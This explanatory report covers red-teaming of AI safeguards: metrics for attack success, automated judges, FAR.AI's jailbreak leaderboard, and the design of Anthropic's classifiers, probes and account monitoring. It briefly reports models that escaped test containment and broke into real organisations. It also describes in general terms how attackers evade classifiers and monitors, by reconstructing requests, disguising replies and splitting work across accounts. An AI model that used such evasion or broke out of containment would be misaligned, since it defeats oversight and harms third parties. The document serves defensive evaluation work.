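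They also want tests to resemble what attackers would do. Many researchers look for one message that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, but real users hold long conversations, and training a model to resist single messages often fails to protect it over several turns. AI agents are also exposed to prompt injection through web pages, files and the output of other software. The tests should cover the company's monitoring too, because many harms require repeated requests, and a company that notices the pattern can ban the user or fix the weakness before much damage is done. To test the monitoring, the red team tries to complete a harmful task without triggering an alert.

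This is good advice for a company with a specific product, but there are several reasons not to make it the rule for all testing. A company may promise too little in its specification, just as it may in its safety framework. Wang and colleagues partly address this by asking red teams to look for harms that the specification omits. They also consider testing every model against a common outside standard, but object that people disagree about what is harmful. People do disagree about violent fiction, but much less about nerve agents.

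Monitoring also helps less when one answer could be catastrophic, because banning a user doesn't retrieve a weapon design they have already copied. Wang and colleagues accept that reliable refusal is critical in such cases, which are the main concern of the companies' safety frameworks. Testing a model is also efficient, since thousands of products may depend on it and a universal jailbreak could affect them all.

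A red team that copied only today's criminals would also miss the contrived attacks that Ball and colleagues warn may become practical later. Scale AI tests models for other companies, as it advertises in *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, so it would get more work if every product needed its own test. That commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but a developer should probably use product tests in addition to model tests against a fixed list of severe harms.

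### Dangerous outputs and disturbing material

A successful attack on a weapons safeguard produces the information that the safeguard was supposed to withhold. Before testing begins, the team needs to decide who may read such answers, where to store them and when to stop. If a partial answer proves that the safeguard has failed, testers don't need to extract the rest. Some material, such as child sexual abuse material in many countries, is illegal to create or possess even for a good purpose, so testers need legal advice before any test that involves it.

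Testers can sometimes substitute a harmless request, such as one for the steps to make a safe compound with similar chemistry. Wang and colleagues warn that this makes the test less realistic. A classifier may ignore a request about the safe compound but block one about the dangerous compound, or the reverse, so testers should report the substitution along with the result.

Adversarial testing can also harm the testers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing content and need mental health support and ways to disengage. Some of Microsoft's testers played distressed users, including people who had lost a relative or said they intended to harm themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond. The company is writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology and medicine. Managers can also let testers decline a subject in advance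 without explaining why.

### Are outside evaluators independent?

An outside evaluator who depends on a developer for money, access or a future job has reasons to test its models gently. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit research group, the standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce wrote its policy to meet that requirement.

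Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. By his account, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose if a competitor owns it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. The evaluator's donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the invented example of an evaluator who once co-founded the company he is assessing and receives a lucrative job offer from it during the assessment.

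An invented example doesn't prove that any evaluator has softened a report. But the gaps are easy to understand, and the Forum's members are writing rules for themselves. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Forum's chair is also Transluce's head of governance. The problem Bak-Coleman raises about future access may be the hardest to fix, because a developer can choose not to invite a critical evaluator back, and no conflict-of-interest form would record that.

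In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published a separate open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It would bar the companies from owning or governing these evaluators, having other significant business with them, or making payment depend on the findings. The evaluators would keep full editorial control. The letter also asks each company to use several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to decide the public verdict.

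Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. An evaluator would then depend less on the company it was assessing, though still on the industry. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to commission annual audits from 2028 by competent auditors who are financially independent of the AI companies. But these audits check whether a developer complies with the law, which an auditor might do without attempting any jailbreaks.

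### Keeping the test contained

To test a model's hacking abilities or safeguards, evaluators often give it tools and a target to attack. If the model can reach the internet from the test environment, it may attack someone else's computers. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had first got around limits on internet access during internal testing. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Charnock and colleagues connect such incidents to weaknesses in monitoring and containment that no outsider had properly examined beforehand.

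Before the model is put in the container, a member of staff should log in with the same tools and permissions the model will have and try to reach systems outside it. Blocking all outgoing connections except a few named ones is safer than listing forbidden destinations. Someone with the authority to stop the test also has to watch it. Telling the model to stay inside can't replace these controls, because it may misunderstand or ignore the instruction, or treat a live server as part of the exercise.

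Strict containment makes a test less realistic. A few imitation websites are a poor copy of the internet, and a model that recognises them as fake may behave differently. Wang and colleagues still consider a sandbox, a sealed test environment, critical for products that connect to the internet, and ask testers to report how far it falls short of real conditions. That seems the right choice, since a break-in can't be undone.

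### What to record about each finding

At Microsoft, the red team finds weaknesses and separate product teams repair them, so the record has to make sense to people who weren't at the test. Microsoft's scheme covers the system, the attacker, the method, the weakness and the impact. The table adds the number of attempts, for the reason Wang and colleagues give, and the proof of repair that *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends.

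| Field | What to record | Bookshop example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact version and settings, and which safeguards were on | The assistant as of 3 March, with the reply filter on |
| Attacker | Skill, access and time | A customer with an ordinary account and no technical skill, 40 minutes |
| Method | The general technique and the steps to repeat it | A request for a reading-group quiz with answers, full transcript attached |
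| Attempts | Every attempt, including failures | Twelve approaches failed; this one worked seven times in ten |
| Weakness | Which safeguard failed, and the suspected reason | The model didn't refuse, and the filter missed a name in a list |
| Impact | What the attacker gained beyond what was already available | Six culprits, four of whom no published review names |
| Proof of repair | What would show that the fault has gone | Quiz requests reveal no endings in any of the fifty bestsellers, and harmless quizzes still work |

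Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers have little insight into why a particular prompt produced a harmful answer, or which other prompts would do the same. Testers' explanations of a failure are therefore often guesses, and the record should keep them separate from what was observed. Otherwise, the product team may repair the wrong thing.

Developers need examples they can reproduce, but if they receive every example, they could train the model to refuse those exact prompts and pass a retest while slightly different prompts still worked. Transluce aims to give developers representative, reproducible examples, but may hold back some attack prompts to check later whether the developer has fixed the broader weakness.

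## Measuring how well safeguards hold

The same red-team records can produce very different scores depending on what the team counts. Suppose the bookshop's testers send ten messages about each of the fifty bestsellers, 500 attempts in all, and 25 attempts get the name of the culprit. The success rate per attempt is 5%. But the assistant has given away half the endings if those successes cover 25 different novels, and 6% if they all concern the same three. Evaluators use "attack success rate" for both kinds of figure, so readers have to check which one a report uses.

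### What each measure hides

The success rate per attempt is easy to calculate and useful for comparing two versions of a model under the same attacks. It doesn't measure what a persistent attacker could achieve, and a team can lower it by adding useless attempts.

Success per goal counts an attack on a harmful request as successful if any attempt works. This is closer to what a patient attacker experiences, but the figure rises with the number of attempts and means little unless that number is reported. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times to each of four models, without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. The counts would probably have been lower if each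 request had been sent only once.

The time or money needed to find a universal jailbreak is a measure closer to what safety frameworks promise, which is protection against attackers with limited resources. But the result depends on who is searching, what tools they have, and how "universal" is defined. The measure also leaves out narrow jailbreaks, and someone who needs a single answer about a nerve agent doesn't need a technique that works on most chemistry requests.

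Graded scores measure how harmful an answer is. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a set of 500 adversarial prompts from Scale AI, has four to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt, such as whether the reply names specific chemicals for making an explosive. A reply's score is the percentage of questions answered yes, which separates vague answers from detailed ones. A model's risk score is the average over all the prompts. However, a risk score of 14 could mean that 14 replies in 100 were fully harmful and the rest harmless, or that every reply was slightly harmful. A model of the first kind is probably much more useful to an attacker.

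### From one attempt to fifty

According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try more than once, so their overall chance of success can be higher.

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over fifty attempts, an attacker therefore has about a 51% chance of at least one success against Astra (1 − 0.986^50) and about a 95% chance against Neon (1 − 0.943^50). That chance reaches 50% after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon.

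The 51% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't. A safeguard may consistently block some requests while missing others. If Astra's 1.4% came entirely from a few requests that always got through, trying one randomly chosen request fifty times would still succeed only 1.4% of the time. On the other hand, attackers learn from their failures, so their fiftieth attempt is better than their first. The developer may also ban them after the tenth. The 51% figure therefore illustrates how small risks add up but doesn't predict what will happen to Astra. According to the news site iAfrica, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

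Figures from part of the company's Arena contests, covering 26 of the 147 models tested there, suggest that the chance of breaking a model's safeguards varies considerably. Gray Swan counts 4,508 people who sent these models 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model's safeguards. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of doing so, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Luck alone could explain this only if most entrants stopped after about ten messages. The totals don't rule that out, but differences in skill and in the difficulty of the targets seem more likely.

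### When no attack succeeds

Suppose testers make 300 random attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut called the rule of three. A thousand failures in a row would put the rate below about 0.3%.

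This bound applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as the test sample, and an adaptive attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. If one possible prompt in a million gets past a safeguard, 300 random trials will almost certainly miss it, but someone who notices that one kind of question gets a slightly fuller reply can work towards that prompt step by step. Failed random trials, however many, put no limit on that person's chance of success. For adaptive attackers, testers can report only how skilled the attackers were and how long they tried without success. The 1,700 hours that Anthropic's defences withstood are a measure of this failed effort, and can't be converted into a probability that the next attacker will fail.

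### How automated judges err

Early benchmarks counted a reply as a refusal if it contained words such as "sorry". Knight and colleagues point out that a model may refuse in the first paragraph of a reply and comply in the second. Most evaluators now use another model to judge replies.

Knight and colleagues used three language models from different companies as judges and took the majority vote on each question. When the panel answered yes, people agreed 92% of the time, and the panel answered yes in 94% of the cases that people had marked yes. OpenAI's o3 did almost as well alone. The panel may mainly protect against the quirks of a single judge, especially when that judge grades models from its own developer.

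Timm and colleagues used one small OpenAI model to give each reply three scores: how far it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply had to pass on all three to count as jailbroken. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies, and the model's judgments matched the final labels on 89% of them. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that weren't jailbroken and missed 23.6% of those that were. FORTRESS's panel also agreed with people about 89% of the time, but it missed only about 6% of what they had marked. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports false alarms and misses separately.

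False alarms matter most when the safeguards are strong. If a judge with FAR.AI's error rates grades 1,000 attempts on a model, and 14 of them succeeded, it will catch about 11 of the 14 and wrongly flag about 23 others. The reported success rate will be 3.4% instead of 1.4%, and two thirds of the apparent successes will be mistakes. An expert who reads all 34 flagged replies can remove these mistakes in an afternoon, but won't find the three real successes the judge missed.

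A judge's failure to detect successful jailbreaks matters most when a technique has to meet a high threshold. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if the judge records success on at least 75% of requests. With a judge that misses almost a quarter of real successes, a technique would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that threshold, assuming the errors were spread evenly. FAR.AI has therefore probably undercounted universal jailbreaks, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

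Timm and colleagues checked the judge carefully, but their check has gaps. Reviewers took a second, blind look at the 84 replies on which the judge and the first labeller had disagreed, and changed 18 of the labels. But a review limited to disagreements can only raise the agreement rate, because it leaves out the cases in which both were wrong. The sample also contained no confirmed jailbreaks of the two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so it can't show how often the judge misses a successful attack on them. Timm and colleagues say that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models. Their evidence about missed attacks comes only from Grok and Gemini, but the differences in the final results are so large that judge error is unlikely to explain them.

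MLCommons recommends checking a judge separately for each family of attacks, because an average can hide poor performance on one of them. For example, a judge might grade plain English well but fail on replies in code. Timm and colleagues instead report errors by domain and by model. They found that the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology but only 11% in cyber.

FAR.AI's labellers were experts in red teaming, not in chemistry or biology. They checked whether an answer was specific enough for a scientist to assess, not whether it would work. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this loss disappears as models become more capable, so a developer shouldn't rely on it.

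### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's toolkit splits known jailbreaks into 67 basic techniques and recombines them automatically. Some carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document. Others disguise the text, give the model a persona, or ask a follow-up question. Together, the techniques can form more than 100 million attacks. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of these at random and had an experienced red teamer put together 500 more.

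The 360 harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that should have little legitimate use, so outside experts reviewed them. The other half state a harmful purpose openly. To save money, the team first tested each attack on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tested it on the domain's full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least three quarters of the full set counted as universal.

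The team tested the models in two separate weeks, beginning on 29 June and 13 July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

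Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Grok and Gemini. The 95% confidence interval for the share of random attacks that worked is roughly 5% to 8% for Grok and 1% to 3% for Gemini. The expert found far more jailbreaks than random search did, but mostly in the same weak areas. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the expert's success rates correlated closely with those of random search.

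The dollar figures are less reliable than the ranking. FAR.AI got the $58 figure for Grok by dividing what it spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so the whole search on Grok must have cost about $3,700. A real attacker would stop after finding one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries one attack at a time, drops it if it does badly on eight requests, and confirms promising ones on about a hundred. This estimate also discounts near-copies of the same trick. It puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at between $102 and $206 for Grok, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, in each domain where random search found one.

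The second estimate changes the order of the domains but not of the models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24. In the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search found anything. The announcement also says $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical report supports a narrower claim, because random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

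The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three. After 1,000 random attacks without a universal jailbreak, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 would be universal. An attacker using the same toolkit would have to try at least 333 on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost about $14,200. If the team had tried 10,000 attacks and still found none, this estimate would have been higher, even with the same models. Grok and Gemini have the same minimum cost for biology, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is better protected than they are in that domain. Even a rate of three in 1,000 would mean that 300,000 of the toolkit's 100 million combinations work.

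FAR.AI says the leaderboard doesn't certify any model as secure. The price is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The tests also leave out automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although experts at the AI Security Institute had found one within six hours in April. OpenAI may have fixed that one before FAR.AI's tests, and the two organisations may define "universal" differently. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat FAR.AI's zeros as proof that a model can resist skilled people who adapt their attacks.

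### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* with the leaderboard. Under version 1.0, developers should protect their models well enough that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends several layers of protection, including filters on requests and replies and monitors that read the model's reasoning. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

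FAR.AI says that failing the standard shows that a model's safeguards are behind the state of the art, though passing it doesn't show that the model is secure. The results support the claim about failing, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted every attack that FAR.AI used against Grok and Gemini.

The leaderboard doesn't include harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A developer that failed could therefore object that its competitors passed by blocking too much. When FAR.AI sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's system rejected all of them before Fable 5 produced a word. But OpenAI's system rejected fewer than 3% of the chemical requests at that stage, and GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry, so blocking requests before they reach the model isn't the only way to pass. FAR.AI didn't test how many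 harmless chemistry questions either company turns away.

### Why scores from different tests can't be compared

MLCommons tested 39 models with AILuminate, a benchmark that uses text attacks and attacks combining text with images. Its "Resilience Gap" is the difference between a model's ordinary safety score and its score under attack. All 39 models scored lower under attack, which is strong evidence against testing safeguards with plain requests alone. However, a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe. For example, a model that handles 98% of harmful requests safely in ordinary use and 85% under attack has a gap of 13 points, while one that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of only 5 points but is less safe in both conditions.

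Knight and colleagues tested 26 models from 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14, but refused 22% of the harmless prompts paired with the adversarial ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and refused fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts. The team also calculated a risk score of 89 for an attacker who could pick whichever model gave the most harmful answer to each prompt. This was higher than any single model's score, which supports FAR.AI's argument that attackers will look for the weakest model.

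| Test | Attacks | Meaning of the score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Combinations of known techniques, fixed in advance | Estimated cost of a technique that works on three quarters of a domain's requests | Narrow jailbreaks and adaptive attackers |
| Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests | Single messages and longer conversations | Chance that one attempt succeeds | The effect of trying again |
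| AILuminate | Text, and text with images | Drop in safety score under attack | How safe the model was to begin with |
| FORTRESS | 500 single messages written by people | Average percentage of harmful points in a reply | Longer conversations, and cyberattacks |

Converting one of these scores into another requires the original attempts, and even two percentages from the same organisation may have different units. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time in Gray Swan's prompt injection test, but that figure covers up to 15 attacks, while Astra's 1.4% for chemical weapons covers one. If the 15 attacks were independent, each would have had about a 0.16% chance of success. The two tests also concern different threats, so the converted figure still doesn't show which model is safer.

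The form of the attack can change the ranking too. Conley and Chang (2026), in *proprietary problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco with about 30,000 single messages and 7,000 longer attacks. The models ranked differently on the two tests. Cisco sells security products and benefits if customers think simple tests are inadequate, but its finding fits Wang and colleagues' warning that resistance to single messages often doesn't carry over to conversations.

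*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a later benchmark with 1,235 adversarial tasks, varies language and setting separately, with prompts in English or Korean and set in the United States or South Korea. An evaluator can then tell whether a model's safeguards fail because of the Korean language or the Korean setting, which can't be determined from an English test score alone.

The choice of attacks can also favour some models. The FORTRESS red teamers developed their prompts by attacking real models, which may have made the prompts especially effective against those and related models. To limit this, the team divided its practice attacks fairly evenly among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers. MLCommons wants evaluators to start from a classification of attacks by how they work and cover every category. This would make it easier to see when two tests had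 used different attacks, though evaluators would still have to agree on requests, judges and scoring.

Comparing two models fairly requires using the same attacks, requests, judge and limit on attempts for both, and reporting each model's exact version and settings. FAR.AI's comparison of the four models it tested comes close to meeting these conditions, but comparing Grok's score in July with another organisation's score for Claude in December would not.

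### How public tests lose value

Once a test is public, developers can train their models on it, either deliberately or because copies end up in the text they collect from the web. The model can then pass the test while reworded prompts still get past its safeguards, as can also happen after training on a red team's examples. Developers also block well-known jailbreaks word for word. Timm and colleagues expected this, so they wrote new versions of the general idea behind most public jailbreaks.

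Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private. Knight and colleagues published 500 adversarial prompts but held back another set. If a new model does much better on the public prompts than on private ones of similar difficulty, its developer has probably trained it on the public set or blocked those prompts specifically. Evaluators can also retire old questions and write new ones. They then need to run both sets on the same models for a while, because otherwise a change in scores may only reflect a change in difficulty.

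Private tests are harder to check because outsiders can't see whether the questions are sensible or whether the judge graded the answers properly. They have to trust the evaluator. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica, but it has also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates. FAR.AI compromised by publishing its methods and results without the working jailbreaks and offering the full version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. They can check the work, but the developers can also train their next models on the jailbreaks, so FAR.AI will need new attacks for those models.

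## Choosing safeguards for the weaknesses found

A developer can't tell from an attack success rate what needs repairing. Staff have to read the records of individual attacks to work out why each one succeeded. The bookshop's assistant might name a culprit because it treats a request for a quiz as harmless, but it might also give the ending away in hints that one customer collects over a week. Training it to refuse quiz requests wouldn't stop it from giving those hints.

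The table matches common findings to safeguards, using the bookshop as the example.

| What the testers found | Safeguard to consider | Main costs | How attackers get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of request reliably gets an ending | Refusal training on that kind of request | Retraining the model, and more refusals of similar harmless requests | They put the request in a form the training didn't include |
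| Many different disguises work | Classifiers on requests and replies | Computing on every message, and false positives | They find a disguise that the model understands and the classifier doesn't |
| The classifier misses disguised replies, or costs too much to run on everything | A probe on the model's internal activations | Building a new probe for each model, and false positives | They find requests that leave the activations looking harmless |
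| Each message is harmless, but together they reveal an ending | Monitoring across a conversation or account | Keeping and analysing customers' messages | They spread the requests over several accounts |
| One customer keeps trying until something works | Restricting or banning the account | Staff time, appeals, and customers wrongly punished | They open another account |

### Refusal training

A developer can repair a failure with more of the training that taught the model to refuse. The new examples come from transcripts in which the model gave harmful help, with the answers corrected. Staff or another model adds variations on the harmful requests, along with similar but harmless requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse the whole subject.

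Training the model to refuse adds no computation to each request, because the tendency to refuse is part of the model. But the developer has to retrain and retest the main model, and the repair may fix less than it appears to. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments at Anthropic in which a model was trained on successful red-team attacks. The improvement didn't reliably carry over to other settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

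Choosing only between answering and refusing also works badly for some subjects. A general explanation of how a vaccine works may be harmless even when a detailed laboratory protocol isn't. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a training method based on the safety of the model's answer rather than a classification of the user's intent. The model can then answer in general terms and leave out details that would help an attacker, much as the bookshop's assistant could discuss a novel's themes without naming the murderer. OpenAI reports that this improved safety most on requests that could serve either good or harmful purposes.

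### Classifiers on requests and replies

An input classifier scores each request for likely harm, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold. An output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The developer sets the thresholds by weighing missed attacks against false positives.

Classifiers are a good choice when testers keep finding new ways to jailbreak the model, because the developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model. They require extra computation for every message, and they fail when an attacker disguises a request in a way the model can interpret but the classifier can't.

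The developer also has to decide what happens after a block. When a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic initially hid another Fable 5 safeguard, which covered work on developing advanced language models. After researchers objected, the company apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. If a safeguard is hidden, testers may mistake a deliberately poor answer for a lack of ability, and neither testers nor users can report a false positive if they don't know that a block has occurred.

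### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more than most developers have about how it builds and revises its classifiers. Nearly all the figures come from its own staff, although the company paid outsiders to attack the system.

The work starts with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. The forbidden content includes help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals. A classifier trained only on forbidden content would tend to block anything about chemistry, and Sharma and colleagues found that such classifiers also resisted attacks less well.

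A model without safety training then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Anthropic adds a lot of ordinary harmless text and trains language models to tell harmful content from harmless content. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, so the system can stop a recipe before it reaches the dangerous step.

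Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours, and plausibly between 3,242 and 7,417, so they describe the effort as "over 3,000" hours.

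However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that blocks nearly half of what people ask can withstand attacks much more easily, so the red teaming is weak evidence about classifiers practical enough to deploy.

Anthropic then revised the system. It greatly expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds, and built the classifiers from a smaller model. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It blocked more than 95% of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. The paper's abstract gives the 3,000 hours of attacks and the 0.38% close together, but people spent those hours attacking the earlier system, not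 the revised one.

The public soon got a chance to attack a version of the system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the paper, describes a week-long demonstration in February in which entrants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. No one succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The system clearly needed another round of revision, although the entrants had some advantages over real attackers, since an automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

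### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that testers found in the earlier design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking material, so that the input classifier misses it, and has the model reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. For example, a customer might ask a bookshop's assistant to refer to every character as a fruit, and a filter that checks only replies would not recognize "The pear did it" as a spoiler.

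Disguises like these also make the model less accurate. On a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because such a wide difference between two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

They therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. It costs about 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen everything and pass on only suspicious exchanges. A suspicious exchange gets a second check instead of an immediate refusal, so the small classifier can be allowed to flag many harmless ones. It passed on about 10% of traffic.

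The final design uses a probe for the initial screening. While a model writes, it computes a long list of activations for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *a*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. A higher *z* means a higher estimated probability of harm. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average *z* over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block. They also give the most weight to the points where the probe's score is highest. Without this weighting, training would penalise the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful reply.

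A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. In an example based on Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. A probe is also hard to fool with a disguise that works only on a reader of the text, because the model must understand the disguised request to answer it. But a probe works only on the model it was built for, and only someone with access to that model's internals can use one. Cunningham and colleagues' probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

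In the complete system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. The table gives the results for each stage of development. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

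| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computing cost, compared with the earlier design | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

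Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak in the strict sense of a technique that gets the system to answer all eight questions. The single high-risk vulnerability they found got it to answer at least six of the eight. That counts as a universal jailbreak by the standard of FAR.AI's leaderboard, which requires 75%.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is encouraging but weak. If it were no better than the old design, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed half the questions and raised the top prize between the tests, so the conditions weren't identical. The evidence that the final system uses less computing is much stronger.

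Anthropic announced that the new system reduced refusals by 87%, from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested the old design themselves, they found that it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop on their own figures is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. These percentages include requests that the system was right to refuse, so they aren't false positive rates.

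A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. No participant found one for the version with the small classifier in front, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Some independent evidence favours Anthropic. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a later model with newer classifiers, although it tested only combinations of known techniques.

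### Watching conversations and accounts

Some attackers split a harmful task into parts that look innocent, so no single message warrants blocking. Red teamers did this in Anthropic's first contest. An exchange classifier can catch this within one conversation, but not if the attacker starts a new conversation for each part.

To catch such an attacker, a developer has to link activity over time. A monitor checks the latest exchange alongside its records of earlier ones for a pattern, such as questions that together cover most of the steps in making a weapon. If the pattern is worrying enough, the system can block the next answer or alert staff. Developers also run slower checks after the conversation ends. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists this retrospective analysis among the model's defences. It happens too late to block the answer that revealed the attacker, but it can expose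 a technique that every real-time check missed.

Monitoring requires the developer to keep users' conversations, or at least records derived from them, and some customers will reasonably refuse to allow this. Monitors also miss attackers who split their work across several accounts.

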